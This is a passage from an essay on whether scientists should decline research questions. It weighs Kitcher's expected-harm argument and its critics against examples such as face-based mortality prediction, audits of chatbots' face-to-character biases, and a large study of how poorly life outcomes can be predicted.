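(1 − q)b − 10q,

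which is negative when q exceeds b/(10 + b).

If b is 0, any positive q makes the expected value negative. Even a 1% chance of acceptance gives −0.1. If b is 1, q must exceed about 9%, and if b is 10, it must exceed 50%. The argument therefore depends mainly on the claim that the group has nothing to gain. Someone who accepts that claim needs to believe only that there is some risk of harm, not that the public is very biased.

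Public bias matters more when the group has something to gain. Suppose the evidence has an 80% chance of being indecisive, a 10% chance of clearly supporting the hypothesis and a 10% chance of clearly refuting it. A public that weighed the evidence properly would accept the hypothesis only if the evidence clearly supported it, so q would be 0.1. A public as biased as (e) describes would also accept it if the evidence were indecisive, so q would be 0.9. If b is 10, the research is worth +8 to the group in the fair-minded society and −8 in the biased one.

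The formula favours research by counting the full benefit to the group even when the evidence is indecisive and the public merely suspends judgement. It also ignores any gains or losses to people outside the group. Kitcher would defend this on the ground that the worst-off have a special claim to protection, but a critic could accept that claim and still think that a large benefit to others should be given some weight.

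### Exceptions, Galileo and the duty to seek the truth

Wilson's defence suggests that Kitcher's argument is short-sighted. Each restriction might prevent some local harm, but a society that got used to restricting research could lose far more than it saved. Kitcher compares this to saying that nobody should ever break a promise because that weakens the practice of promising. People can generally keep their promises and still break one when keeping it would clearly do more harm than good. Scientists could likewise support free inquiry except where the harm is clear.

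The reply protects the general practice, but much then depends on how often a case is clear. By Kitcher's own rule, the doubt he admits about (a) and (b) should count in favour of research on sex and race until somebody does the sociological work.

Another objection is that defenders of orthodoxy could once have used the same argument. Followers of Aristotle might have said that studying the Earth's motion would bring nothing but loss, and devout Victorians might have said the same about the origin of species. The modern belief in equality may owe something to scientists who ignored such warnings. Kitcher questions how much science contributed to that belief, but his main reply is that Galileo and Darwin contradicted almost everyone around them. Public bias worked against their conclusions, so condition (c) did not hold. Researchers who report natural racial differences contradict what academics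 and officials say in public, but they agree with what many other people privately suspect. Kitcher claims only that enough people share this suspicion, including powerful people, to distort how the public judges the evidence. They need not be a majority of those outside universities.

This distinguishes Galileo from modern race researchers only if Kitcher is right about private opinion. Private opinion varies between countries and generations, so his argument fits Hagendorff's conclusion that no list of forbidden topics holds for all times and places.

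Someone might instead hold that scientists have a duty to seek important truths whatever the consequences. Kitcher answers that the duty to protect people whose lives already go badly is much less controversial, and that the research is unlikely to find the truth anyway. The second point depends on condition (d), that the evidence will be indecisive. If a new method could settle the question, it would be harder to say which duty was stronger.

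A defender of research could also invoke a right to free inquiry. Kitcher replies that respecting a right imposes burdens, and that nobody has a right to inquire when those burdens fall unfairly on people who are already disadvantaged. He compares such research to hate speech, which can drive its victims out of public debate and leave them less free to deliberate. The comparison is imperfect because people shout racial insults to silence others, whereas a scientific paper at least presents evidence that its targets can dispute, if they have the training and somewhere to publish. Kitcher's point holds to the extent that papers have the same effect as insults, which again needs evidence.

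### Whether the asymmetries are real

Most of these replies assume that the five conditions hold somewhere. Cordero (2005), in *Contemporary Nativism, Scientific Texture, and the Moral Limits of Free Inquiry*, concludes that the argument fails because some of its key premises are unconvincing. He appeals to the role of inquiry when all beliefs are fallible, the nature of belief in modern natural science, and the moral dimension of research. If scientists can be wrong about anything, past bad research on race and sex is a reason for caution but does not guarantee that future research will be equally bad.

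Noah Carl (2018) attacks the political asymmetry more directly in *How Stifling Debate Around Race, Genes and IQ Can Do Harm*. He argues that nobody has shown empirically that the costs of discussing such topics outweigh the benefits, and that suppressing the discussion can itself do harm. One of his reasons is that equality is a moral principle, which no discovery about genes could refute. If people call a scientific hypothesis racist and strong evidence for it later appears, he says, more of them will conclude that racism was right.

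The complaint about evidence is similar to what Kitcher concedes about (a) and (b). The Carnegie Council's review of *Science, Truth, and Democracy* also quotes a later passage in which Kitcher says that "we know remarkably little" about how inquiry affects the quality of people's lives. But Kitcher expects defenders of the research to show that the harm will not follow, while Carl expects opponents to show that it will. A reasonable person might want less proof for a scientist's private decision to study something else than for a rule that binds everyone. Psychologists have run experiments on some of the feared harms, so the dispute need not depend only on who has the burden of proof.

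Carl's point about morality is logically sound, since facts about average differences do not imply that anyone deserves worse treatment. But Kitcher's argument concerns what people will do, and people often draw conclusions that do not follow. They may abandon a moral principle because of a discovery that does not undermine it, especially if some of them were already looking for a reason to.

In a paper dated January 2025, Michael Woodley of Menie, Carl and others argued that proposed limits on race research would backfire, partly by blocking studies that support environmental explanations of racial differences. In *Weaponizing Value Freedom in Defense of Race Science*, Hicks (2024) uses Kitcher's asymmetries to reply that the public would tend to reject or play down such studies anyway. Hicks adds that even a study designed to refute a natural racial hierarchy implies that the hierarchy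 is still a serious scientific possibility.

In the first reply, Hicks assumes the public bias that Carl thinks nobody has demonstrated. Hicks mentions that the gunman in the 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo, New York, cited race research in his manifesto. One extremist's use of the research is a grave harm, but it is little evidence of how ordinary readers weigh findings. The point about implication is the purest form of the claim that inquiry itself does harm, because it applies whatever the study finds. Its strength depends on how widely people already believe the insult being studied. A laboratory that announces a study of an insult nobody had taken seriously may lend it respectability, but testing it in public adds much less if millions of people already believe it.

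### Leaving the field to the unscrupulous

Even if the conditions hold, careful scientists may not help by withdrawing. According to Eigi, Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin argued in 2007 that scientists who accept Kitcher's argument would leave the field to those who reject it. Some of those who remained would probably believe that the disadvantaged are innately inferior, and their findings would make matters worse. In *The Ethics of Inquiry and Engagement*, Aikin and Talisse also object that Kitcher's duty covers even research that promises to debunk racist and sexist views. They say he thinks such research should be prohibited, but he argues only that scientists should refrain from it.

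The expected-value example shows why their objection is serious. Suppose that b is 0 and that the unscrupulous researchers would have a 60% chance of persuading the public if careful researchers left the field. The expected value for the group would then be −6. If the careful researchers stayed and reduced the chance to 50%, it would be −5. Both figures are negative, so the group would be better off if nobody did the research. But careful researchers cannot bring that about alone, and the group is better off if they stay. Kitcher's conclusion is a good guide for a whole field acting together, but not always for one member when others will carry on.

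One of Kitcher's own observations supports Talisse and Aikin. He says that researchers who announce evidence for equality only offset the damage done by more dramatic claims of inequality. If that damage has already been done, offsetting it benefits the group, so b would be greater than 0.

Kitcher answered Talisse and Aikin in 2007. According to Eigi, he argued that in some cases nobody else would take up the abandoned research. In others, conscientious scientists could counter unscrupulous researchers' bad work by exposing its fallacies, without adding studies of their own.

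That is a good answer where critics can find the flaw in the published work, but it is less reassuring in machine learning, where others may well take up an abandoned question because the photographs and software are cheap. Criticism may also require new experiments. Bowyer and colleagues trained a similar classifier to show that a reported criminality detector might only be recognising where its pictures came from. A rule that allowed them to write a critical essay but not to run that test would have protected the original study from this evidence.

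Talisse and Aikin's other objection is that scientists could hardly plan anything long-term if they had to stop whenever a social danger appeared. Scientists in different countries may have to commit themselves to a project for years, and they cannot foresee everything their results will be relevant to. This is a strong objection to a duty that covers distant and unexpected consequences, but it has little force against a duty not to start a small study whose likely misuse is obvious from its title.

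### Criticism in a diverse community

Longino's account of science suggests a way to deal with biased research without stopping anyone from doing it. She argues that data support a hypothesis only together with background assumptions that connect the two. For example, a researcher who infers a group's natural ability from its achievements assumes that biology largely determines achievement. Scientists often fail to notice such assumptions if everyone around them shares them. When most primatologists were men, they concentrated on aggression between males. As more women joined the field, they paid attention to a wider range of behaviour and proposed new hypotheses.

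Longino therefore treats objectivity as something a community achieves through criticism. The community needs recognised places to publish criticism, shared standards for judging it, a readiness to change in response, and equal intellectual authority among its members. The more a community falls short of these standards, the less its claims deserve to count as knowledge. Eigi applies this to the research that worried Kitcher. She says that, judging from Kitcher's descriptions, much of human sociobiology ignored relevant criticism, so other people may refuse to accept its claims or to base policy on them. Nobody has to stop the research, and scientists with different assumptions can develop rival theories.

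Longino's remedy avoids the problem of careful scientists leaving the field. In *The Third Way* (Kitcher, 2002), Kitcher called her positive account "interesting and fruitful", although he found her pluralism unclear. But criticism among scientists changes what scientists accept, while Kitcher's condition (e) concerns what most people believe. If newspapers and politicians keep citing a study after specialists have rejected it, the group still suffers. Longino's remedy lowers q only to the extent that the public listens to scientists.

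Longino says that scientists must actively cultivate dissenting points of view, but racists dissent from the consensus too. In 2011 Hicks argued that Longino's standards appear to require the community to cultivate racist and sexist scientists, even Nazis. Kirstin Borgerson accepts that theories like Longino's allow bigots to express their views and have them considered. Longino's defenders often reply that racist scientists ignore criticism and so forfeit their place in the community.

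Hicks rejects that defence in a more recent article, because it is hard to establish whether a researcher has responded adequately to decades of technical criticism, and outsiders could argue about it indefinitely. Hicks also thinks the defence misses the point, since a Nazi scientist who answered every critic would still hold odious views. Kristina Rolin argues instead that racist doctrines violate Longino's requirement of equality by denying some people intellectual authority because of who they are. Hicks agrees that the solution is an open commitment to people's equality as members of society, and accepts that this commitment is politically controversial.

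Hicks wants scientists to marginalise racist research without banning it. Funders, journals and conferences would demand a stronger case before supporting it, and the more harm they could foresee, the stronger the case would have to be. They might demand much less of research meant to challenge racist claims.

Such a sliding standard is more flexible than a ban and suits the uncertainty about Kitcher's conditions, but it could distort the evidence. If journals regularly demanded less of studies expected to support equality, readers would have reason to discount those studies even when they were right. Reviewers could reduce this danger by demanding more evidence that a project is worth its risks, while holding the methods and results of every study to the same standard.

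### Why Kitcher rejects bans

Kitcher concludes that research is wrong when his conditions hold, but he argues against banning it. He expects a ban to make the prejudice worse, and writes that "the 'cure' is worse than the 'disease'". If a government forbade research on race and intelligence, many people would assume it was hiding an unpleasant truth, and those who broke the ban could present themselves as heirs of Galileo. People who understood the asymmetries would avoid the research without a ban, and everyone else would think the ban illegitimate.

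Kitcher doubts that withdrawing public money would work any better, and he suspects that even arguments like his own might backfire. He also doesn't expect scientists to stop voluntarily, because those who want to study racial differences will read the history differently from him or say that their new methods avoid the old mistakes. He ends by recommending research into when open debate works, what makes it break down and how to prevent that.

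Victor (2013), in *Scientific Research and Human Rights*, calls Kitcher's reasoning "the banning dilemma" and accuses him of inconsistency. On Victor's reading, Kitcher wants scientists to discourage harmful research through their profession's informal standards. Victor objects that someone who suspects a cover-up behind a law will also suspect one behind professional disapproval. Legal limits would at least protect vulnerable groups, including from scientists who ignore informal standards.

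The accusation is only partly fair, because Kitcher admits that softer measures could also backfire. But that leaves him with a moral conclusion and no reliable way to make anyone follow it. He also gives no evidence that bans have the effect he predicts. A ban might increase suspicion but still prevent enough bad research to leave the group better off.

Victor draws on Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 as a model. Under Title VII, a hiring rule can be illegal if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if the employer did not intend the harm. Employers can defend such a rule by showing that the business needs it, as a fire service might for a test of lifting strength. Victor suggests that scientists, like employers, control access to social goods and should face similar restrictions. Victor's example is medical research that left out women and minorities, so that doctors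 knew less about suitable doses for them. The US National Institutes of Health began requiring researchers to include both groups in 1990.

The comparison works well for clinical trials, where the researchers themselves decide who takes part. It is weaker for a published claim about a group's abilities, which harms people only when employers, officials or neighbours act on it. A law against disparate impact would usually already apply to those who act on the claim.

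Kourany (2016), in *Should Some Knowledge Be Forbidden?*, also argues for tighter restrictions on research into cognitive differences between races and between sexes. She points out that scientists have documented the harm that claims of such differences do to women and Black people, and that everyone already accepts some constraints on research. In Hicks's summary, these constraints include ethical review, rules about including women and minority men in clinical trials, and limits on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. All of them restrict scientists in order to protect other people's rights, and Kourany thinks the right to equality deserves similar protection. She proposes a national advisory board for social research.

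These precedents show that scientific freedom is not absolute, but they don't settle how far it should be limited here. A virus can escape and kill people whatever anyone believes about it, while a claim about intelligence does harm through the beliefs and choices of those who hear it. Her later chapter *Might Scientific Ignorance Be Virtuous?* begins with the legal protection that restrictions would have to overcome. A 1966 United Nations treaty requires states to respect the freedom needed for research, and under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, research "shall be free of constraint".

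### The five conditions and criminality from faces

Kitcher's chapter does not cover facial analysis, and the following application of his conditions to predicting criminality from faces is the author's own. His argument requires an already underprivileged group. Wu and Zhang reported that the men they labelled criminal had more curved upper lips, but men with such lips have no history of exclusion. The argument fits better if the group is a racial minority that people once openly called criminal by nature. C is then a set of facial features common in that minority, and R is the role of a law-abiding citizen.

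The first half of condition (a) is plausible. If a study appeared to show that software can detect criminality from a face, it could revive the belief that members of the minority look like criminals because they are criminals. The second half, that contrary evidence would change little, is less certain. Buolamwini and Gebru's audit exposed a different fault in facial analysis, and companies improved their products afterwards. Evidence against a technology can therefore help a disadvantaged group even if it doesn't reduce private prejudice.

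The harm in (b) could be more direct than in Kitcher's examples, because the study produces a classifier that police could use. But the group could also benefit if a police force already used such software, because a study that discredited it might stop officers from questioning innocent people. In that case, b would be well above 0.

Arithmetic gives condition (c) some support. Wu and Zhang's classifier is 89% accurate, but they put the chance that a man it flags is a criminal at 4.39%. A reader who mistook the first figure for the second would overestimate that chance roughly twentyfold. An unprejudiced reader could make this mistake, although prejudice might make a reader less likely to check.

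Condition (d) does not hold as Kitcher wrote it. He imagined evidence that leaves the hypothesis with a probability of about 0.5, but mismatched photographs provide almost no evidence that criminality shows in the face, so a careful reader would have no reason to raise a very low starting probability. The argument can still work if a worthless study makes the public nearly certain, but that requires an even stronger bias than (e) describes. The hostile reaction to Wu and Zhang's paper suggests that many people would not be convinced, though a few police chiefs or employers who were might be enough to cause the harm.

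The verdict also depends on how researchers study the question. Suppose, for illustration, that one team trains a classifier on mismatched photographs and advertises its accuracy. This work has a 30% chance of persuading people with power over the group, and otherwise brings the group a benefit of 0.5. With the harm still at 10, the expected value is 0.35 − 3, or −2.65. A second team tests whether a detector already on sale can tell convicts from their identical twins, and publishes the detector's failures. If this work has a 5% chance of misleading the same people and otherwise brings a benefit of 2, the expected value is 1.9 − 0.5, or +1.4. Both teams are investigating whether faces reveal criminality, but on these figures Kitcher's argument gives only the first team a reason to stop.

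## What is lost when a question is dropped

The benefits in the example of the two research teams were made up. Real ones are hard to measure because a study that never took place has no findings. The nearest thing to evidence is existing research that a broad rule against reading faces, or against predicting people's lives, might have prevented.

### Predicting survival from patients' faces

Two medical studies from autumn 2026 show what patients might lose. *The Lancet Digital Health* published one of them on 19 October, and *Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models for Health Recognition Using Face Photographs (FAHR-Face)*, by Haugg, Lee and colleagues (2025), is an earlier version of it. The researchers, many of them at the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, first trained a neural network to fill in hidden parts of more than 40 million ordinary photographs of faces. They then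 trained it on photographs of about 34,000 cancer patients who had received radiotherapy, along with records of how long each patient had lived. The finished model gives each patient a risk score between 0 and 1.

The team tested the model on about 3,800 other patients from the same hospitals. According to a Chinese news report on the published study, 虎嗅网's *看面相断生死，AI居然真做到了？* (2026), 64 of the 122 patients with the highest scores died within 90 days (52.5%), compared with 20 of the 975 with the lowest scores (2.1%). Most patients scored between these two groups. Across the whole test group, the model correctly ranked which of two patients would die first about 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The scores also predicted survival among 4,892 patients at a clinic in the Netherlands.

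The evidence is thinner for ethnic minorities, since about 88% of the American test patients were White. Haugg and colleagues found that higher scores were associated with higher death rates among White, Black and Asian patients, after adjusting for age, type of cancer and other factors. The estimate for Hispanic patients was too imprecise to distinguish no effect from a thirtyfold increase. The team also built a model that estimates age from the face, and patients who looked at least five years older than they were died at a 21% higher rate than the others. But Miroslaw Bober, a professor of machine learning at the University of Surrey, pointed out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study testing an AI tool using a face photograph* that this measure was not significantly associated with survival among Black patients after adjustment.

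*Nature Communications* published the other study in November. Researchers at the University of Copenhagen used nearly 28,000 photographs that emergency department staff at Herlev Hospital in Denmark had taken to avoid mixing up patients. IT之家's *丹麦最新研究：只靠一张面部照片，AI就有望帮患者预测死亡风险* (2026) reports that they compared their model with the early warning score that hospitals calculate from breathing, pulse, blood pressure and similar signs. The senior author said the model was 34% better at predicting early deaths. Among patients whom staff had rated as low-risk, it also identified a group whose risk of dying was more than 13 times as high as that of the others. The danger could be fairly small, for example 13 deaths in 1,000 compared with one in 1,000, but a busy emergency department would still want to know who these patients were.

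Neither study shows that the software helps patients. Bober noted that the cancer team had no record of the doctors' own assessments of their patients' general health, so nobody knows whether the model adds anything to those assessments. In *Decoding biological age from face photographs using deep learning*, Zalay, Bontempi and colleagues (2023) reported that an earlier tool for estimating age from faces improved physicians' predictions for patients receiving palliative treatment, but a better prediction does not guarantee better treatment.

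The Chinese commentator 老孙去也 (2026), in *AI开始给人“看相”，还能预卜生死*, notes that some of the photographs in the Danish data may date from as late as 30 days after admission, when they could no longer help staff decide whom to treat first. He also warns that a high risk of death does not make treatment worthless. A doctor who forgot this might withhold a treatment that would have helped. If a rule had stopped both studies, patients would so far have lost a promising but unproven possibility.

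### Illness and character

The medical studies, like the studies of criminality, trained neural networks on labelled faces, but the labels were very different. A hospital can establish whether a patient has died without relying on anyone's opinion of them. Prejudice can still affect the label indirectly, because people who receive worse care may die sooner, and a model could learn this pattern.

The face is also plausibly linked to the target. Doctors have known since antiquity that severe illness can leave a patient pale and gaunt, with sunken eyes. The cancer model relied mainly on the area below the eyes and around the nose, although nobody has shown which bodily changes it detected. Patients who died and patients who survived came from the same hospitals, so the model could not succeed simply by recognising the source of a picture. It might still have used clues to a patient's situation,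 such as whether they were lying in bed.

Whether a rule against reading faces would have stopped this research depends on its wording. A rule against inferring character would have allowed both studies, as would Bowyer and colleagues' proposal to reject papers that take the pictures for each label from different sources. Stark and Hutson's definition of physiognomic AI probably covers at least the age model, since it includes software that infers legally protected status from bodily characteristics, and American law protects older workers from discrimination. Their proposal to abolish all physiognomic AI might have ended a project that had nothing to do with character.

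A narrow rule would not remove every danger, because people other than doctors can use medical software. *A Facial Foundation Model for Clinical Biomarker Prediction and Real‐World Mobile Deployment* describes a model that estimates 62 health markers from a photograph and could run as a smartphone app. In four outside groups, the median correlation between its estimates and the real values was 0.172, which means the estimates explained about 3% of the variation. For red blood cells, the correlation was 0.478, and the estimates explained about 23%. An insurer could use such an app to screen applicants without asking them about their health. Legislators could forbid insurers to do that while letting hospitals continue the research.

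### What a face reveals and what a model infers

Researchers can also study what an AI model infers from a face without claiming that the inferences are true. Such an audit needs only the faces and the model's outputs, whereas a study of what faces reveal has to compare each face with a fact about the person.

Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026) ran such an audit for *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*. In 13 experiments with nearly 8,000 trials, they showed chatbots pairs of pictures and asked them to choose one. Most of the pictures were computer-generated faces, which earlier researchers had altered step by step to look more or less competent or trustworthy to human viewers. The faces belonged to no real person, so there was no correct answer. An unbiased chatbot would have refused to choose, or picked each face about half the time.

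| Model | Chose the face that people find more competent | Recommended the person with that face for a job or investment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 95.7% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.0% | 89.4% |

The recommendations were about whom to hire as a university president, whose start-up to invest in and who should manage a retirement portfolio. Lehr and colleagues had thought newer models with better reasoning might overcome the bias, but GPT-5 was more biased than GPT-4o on both tasks.

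The researchers tested judgements about crime only on GPT-4o. They asked it which of two people was more likely to be a serial killer, to be arrested for human trafficking or to defraud the public. GPT-4o chose the less trustworthy-looking face 68.7% of the time, and 91.1% when the faces differed most. Before the experiment, the researchers dropped questions that GPT-4o would not answer, so these figures don't measure how often it refuses to discuss criminality.

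The chatbots also had only the faces to judge by. A model that always picks the more competent-looking of two strangers might give looks little weight when it also has their work histories. Lehr and colleagues did test whether the bias was an artefact of making GPT-4o choose, by having it rate single faces from 1 to 9. The features that make a face look competent explained 81% of the variation in its ratings, compared with less than 4% in ratings by people. This probably exaggerates the difference, because repeated answers from one model are likely to agree more than answers from many people.

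Developers have since released new models, so the percentages may be out of date, but there is little reason to expect the bias to disappear by itself. An older audit, *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (2024), found that models trained on the largest dataset generally had the most human-like biases. *Generative AI Exhibits the Attractiveness Halo Effect In Judging the Personality* (Yonemitsu and Imano, 2026) reported a related bias, with AI rating attractive people as more intelligent and trustworthy.

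A broad enough rule against research on faces and competence would stop audits like these while the chatbots remained in use. Employers who let a chatbot compare job applicants on video would then have no way to learn about the problem, and neither would the applicants.

Even a rule that exempted audits could weaken them. Lehr and colleagues call the chatbots' judgements errors because earlier research found that people's impressions of faces have little or no basis in reality. Reaching that finding required comparing impressions with facts about real people, which means asking what faces reveal.

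When software successfully predicts careers from faces, the question of whether faces reveal personality is easy to confuse with the question of whether they affect how people are treated. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, describes a study in which software inferred personality from photographs of MBA graduates and researchers used the results to predict their careers. The graduates had not taken personality tests, although the researchers had checked the software on other data. If employers favour people who look competent, a photograph could predict someone's career whatever their personality. The magazine notes that facial features plausibly affect how other people see someone. An experiment that gave employers identical applications with different faces would help separate the two explanations.

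### When an audit builds a detector

Datta and colleagues found that models can refuse to guess someone's sexual orientation and still reproduce stereotypes about it. They took 1,002 computer-generated faces and asked two image models, one from OpenAI and one from Google, to redraw each person to look, for example, Hispanic and gay or Black and straight. Google's model refused almost none of these requests. OpenAI's refused between 17% and 30%, depending on the collection the faces came from.

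The researchers trained classifiers to tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones, and the classifiers were right 83% to 88% of the time. When both sets of pictures came from the same kind of request, accuracy fell to about 50%, so the first result reflected a systematic difference between the pictures. In another experiment, the researchers asked the models to redraw people as having or not having a criminal record. The models complied with more than 97% of requests, and classifiers distinguished the two sets with 71% to 87% accuracy. The stereotypes also carried over into text. When the researchers asked the models to describe the redrawn people as characters in a novel, without mentioning the earlier request, the "gay" ones were more likely to work in fashion or theatre.

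This audit created something close to the detectors that critics of Wang and Kosinski feared. The classifiers had learned from caricatures, so on photographs of real people they would mainly pick out those who fit a stereotype. A police officer who trusted them could still do a lot of harm. The researchers acknowledge that their dataset could help with profiling, so they plan to share it only with vetted researchers and used no real faces in their main experiments.

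They could have reduced the risk further by having people count visible features, such as hair length, in each set of pictures. This would not have produced an automatic detector, though it might have missed subtler differences. Lehr and colleagues avoided the problem because they only put questions to existing chatbots.

Kosinski defended publishing his own research as a warning. That defence is stronger for these audits, because OpenAI and Google can change their models.

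### Finding out that a prediction fails

Research can also show that a prediction does not work, which is useful when companies and governments are already selling or using similar predictions. In October 2026, Emily Cantrell and three colleagues published the broadest such test so far, the study of life outcomes that left out sexual orientation. They used a survey that has followed children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000. They tried to predict 484 outcomes at age 15 from more than 15,000 pieces of information about each family, gathered between the child's birth and age nine. The outcomes included household income, the teenager's health, whether a school had ever suspended or expelled them, and how often they had sold drugs. The researchers trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome.

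They measured success with

R² = 1 − (the model's squared error) / (the squared error from predicting the average for everyone).

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the average for everyone has an R² of 0. The median across the 484 outcomes was 0.03, and for 31% of them the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. If 20% of teenagers have been suspended, predicting a 20% chance for each gives an average squared error of 0.160, and a model with an R² of 0.03 would reduce that only to about 0.155.

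A few outcomes were much more predictable. The R² was 0.63 for whether the child's parents were married to each other, 0.62 for height and 0.53 for household income. But complicated models seldom did much better than simple ones. Cantrell and colleagues compared each complicated model with one that used a single piece of information, and the median improvement in R² was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, it was only 0.06.

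Wang and colleagues had already argued that people's lives are hard to predict. The new results show how common this difficulty is in one rich dataset and which outcomes are exceptions. No one could have worked this out from general principles. A rule against predicting misconduct by teenagers would have removed drug dealing and suspensions from the outcomes studied, leaving less evidence against any tool later sold to predict them.

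The results do not prove that these outcomes are unpredictable. Cantrell and colleagues have so far used half of their sample, 2,121 families, and are keeping the other half for a final check. They note that newer methods, or the much larger records some governments hold, might improve the predictions. A low score can also be useful when it is used to offer cheap, harmless help, though it would be a poor reason to take a child from its parents.

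Not every attempt at prediction produces useful evidence of failure. Wu and Zhang's design could hardly have produced a low score. Cantrell and colleagues, by contrast, tested their models on families whose data they had not used to build or choose the models, and published the disappointing results.

### How well people forecast harm

Someone who declines to study a question to prevent harm has to predict how other people would react to the answer. In 2023 the psychologist Cory Clark and three colleagues tested such predictions in *Harm Hypervigilance in Public Reactions to Scientific Evidence*. In two studies, 1,865 American adults read about controversial findings, including a lack of evidence for racial discrimination in police shootings and evidence that children with same-sex parents do as well as other children. Some participants said how they would react themselves. Others estimated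 how many people would react in each way.

Participants consistently overestimated harmful reactions and underestimated helpful ones, even when they could earn money for accuracy. The more they overestimated the harm, the more willing they tended to be to censor research. If editors and ethics committees make the same mistake, they will turn down research that would have done little damage.

However, the benchmark is open to doubt because it relies on what people say about themselves. Suppose participants predict that 30% of people would react harmfully, but only 15% say that they would. If a third of those who would react harmfully hide it, the true figure is 22.5%, and participants overestimated by 7.5 percentage points rather than 15. Averages can also miss the most serious dangers, since a finding that affects almost nobody may still encourage one violent extremist or one police chief.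 Editors may also judge people's reactions better or worse than members of the public do.

Other experiments have measured how reading about group differences affects people. In 2006, Ilan Dar-Nimrod and Steven Heine reported in *Science* that women who had read that sex differences in mathematics were genetic did worse on a mathematics test than women who had read that the differences came from experience. The result resembles stereotype threat, the idea that reminding people of a stereotype makes them perform worse. Larger studies have since weakened the evidence for it. In 2018, Paulette Flore and colleagues found no such effect on the mathematics scores of more than 2,000 Dutch secondary-school students, although they did not test the effect of reading claims about genes.

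Brian Donovan's experiments in American schools are closer to Kitcher's worry about prejudice. In a study published in 2017, he randomly assigned 135 pupils to read biology lessons that either mentioned racial differences in bones and genetic disease or left race out. Over three months, the pupils who read about race came to see larger genetic differences between races and became less interested in mixing with people of other races. The lessons did not mention intelligence or character. The sample was small, but the study is better evidence of harm than a survey of intentions because Donovan compared similar pupils and followed them over time.

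Donovan's later work suggests the opposite. In 2019, he and his colleagues reported three randomised trials in which teenagers and adults learned how much people vary genetically within races and how little between them. Their scores on measures of prejudice fell, at least for a while, whereas Kitcher's political asymmetry requires that evidence against natural inequality barely reduce prejudice. A carefully planned lesson may, however, reduce prejudice more than a newspaper story about a new study.

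Donovan's results suggest that the effect of a controversial finding depends on what people learn and how it is presented. Taken together, the experiments don't support assuming that such findings are generally harmful or generally harmless. A researcher worried about a finding could test a draft summary on volunteers before deciding whether to publish, which would be more reliable than guessing its effect.

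### Silence among specialists

Fear of the reaction can also distort what a field appears to believe. For *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, published in 2024, Clark and a larger group of colleagues interviewed 41 American psychology professors in 2021 and then surveyed 470. They asked about ten contentious claims on subjects such as sex, race and discrimination. For every claim, some professors were completely certain it was true and others were completely certain it was false. Professors who were more confident that the claims were true reported more self-censorship. Almost all the professors worried about social penalties for saying what they believed, and tenured professors worried as much as untenured ones.

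Suppose that 40 of 100 specialists accept a claim and 60 reject it. If half of those who accept it stay silent while everyone else speaks, an outsider will hear 20 voices for the claim and 60 against, and will put support at 25% when it is 40%. This matters because a common reason for dropping a hypothesis is that specialists have already settled it. When some of them are afraid to disagree, their apparent agreement is weaker evidence that the question is settled.

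The silent professors' confidence in their views does not show that they were right. Professors who felt strongly about censorship may have been more likely to answer the survey, which would make the problem look bigger than it is. Some may have stayed silent out of the restraint that Kitcher recommends, because they thought a claim was true but did not want to hurt anyone by repeating it. Most of the professors thought moral objections to a study's conclusions did not justify suppressing it, so the pressure they feared may have come from a minority of their colleagues. An anonymous survey can at least reveal such hidden disagreement before a journal or funder treats a question as closed.

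## Criteria for deciding which questions to decline

Several groups have proposed criteria for distinguishing dangerous research questions from useful ones, so that researchers can avoid the first without giving up the second. Most of these groups were not thinking mainly about faces, so it takes some work to see what their criteria imply for a detector of criminality or sexual orientation.

### A grid of harms and benefits

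Cantrell and colleagues had to decide whether to predict each of hundreds of facts about American teenagers and their families. They made their ethical decisions in 2022, before they knew how poorly most of the predictions would work. For each outcome, they asked whether they could reasonably foresee anyone in the United States using predictions of it to harm many people, and whether they could foresee anyone using them to help many people. Each pair of answers led to a default decision.

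| | Could help many people | Could not help many people |
|---|---|---|
| **Could not harm many people** | Predict | Predict |
| **Could harm many people** | Predict by default, but discuss as a team | Do not predict by default, but discuss as a team |

They started with 1,659 possible outcomes and predicted 484. They excluded nearly all the others for technical reasons, for example because only some families had to answer the question. The ethical framework removed just two outcomes: whether the teenager had ever liked a girl "as more than just a friend", and whether the teenager had ever liked a boy in that way. The team thought that models predicting these outcomes could do harm, and foresaw no benefit. They kept drug dealing and school suspensions. A school could use predictions of suspension to get rid of pupils, but it could also use them to find pupils who need support, and a foreseeable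 benefit is enough to reverse the default.

The grid is quick to use, which matters with hundreds of outcomes, but it measures the size of a benefit or harm only by whether it affects "many people". A prediction that would save thousands of lives and embarrass thousands of people falls in the same cell as one that would slightly help thousands and put thousands in prison, and only the team's discussion can separate them. The grid also leaves out the data used to make the prediction. Predicting convictions from case files might help a probation service decide whom to offer housing. Predicting them from faces would help nobody if faces carry no such information, so anyone who uses the grid for facial analysis should consider the outcome and the photograph together.

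### How easily others could misuse a result

Hagendorff proposes criteria only for danger. He rates knowledge on five dimensions: how much harm its misuse could do, how soon, how easily people could obtain it, how much skill they would need, and how aware others are of its existence or misuse. He adds questions such as whether the harm would be permanent, whether anyone could trace its source, and whether victims could get redress.

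A detector of sexual orientation rates badly on most of these dimensions. People in many countries could suffer, the photographs and software are easy to obtain, and victims might never learn why the police had singled them out. Hagendorff advises "stronger caution" in publishing such work. He also lists propensity to criminality among the sensitive traits that people use machine learning to detect, but none of his five dimensions concerns whether a detector works or what benefits it might have. He gives no rule for combining the ratings.

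Easy access raises the danger but also makes one team's restraint less effective, so a high danger rating doesn't show that declining would do much good. If anyone can build a detector from free software, one team prevents little of the harm by declining. Declining would be very effective if a single laboratory held the necessary data, even though the danger would be lower for the moment.

Hagendorff is ambivalent about declining research questions. He concludes that limits should apply to how researchers share their results, not to "legitimate research questions". Earlier in the article, he says that in some areas ethics requires researchers to refrain from doing or publishing research. The two statements are consistent only if the questions in those areas are not legitimate, but his dimensions do not define legitimacy.

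### A disputed paper on prison terms

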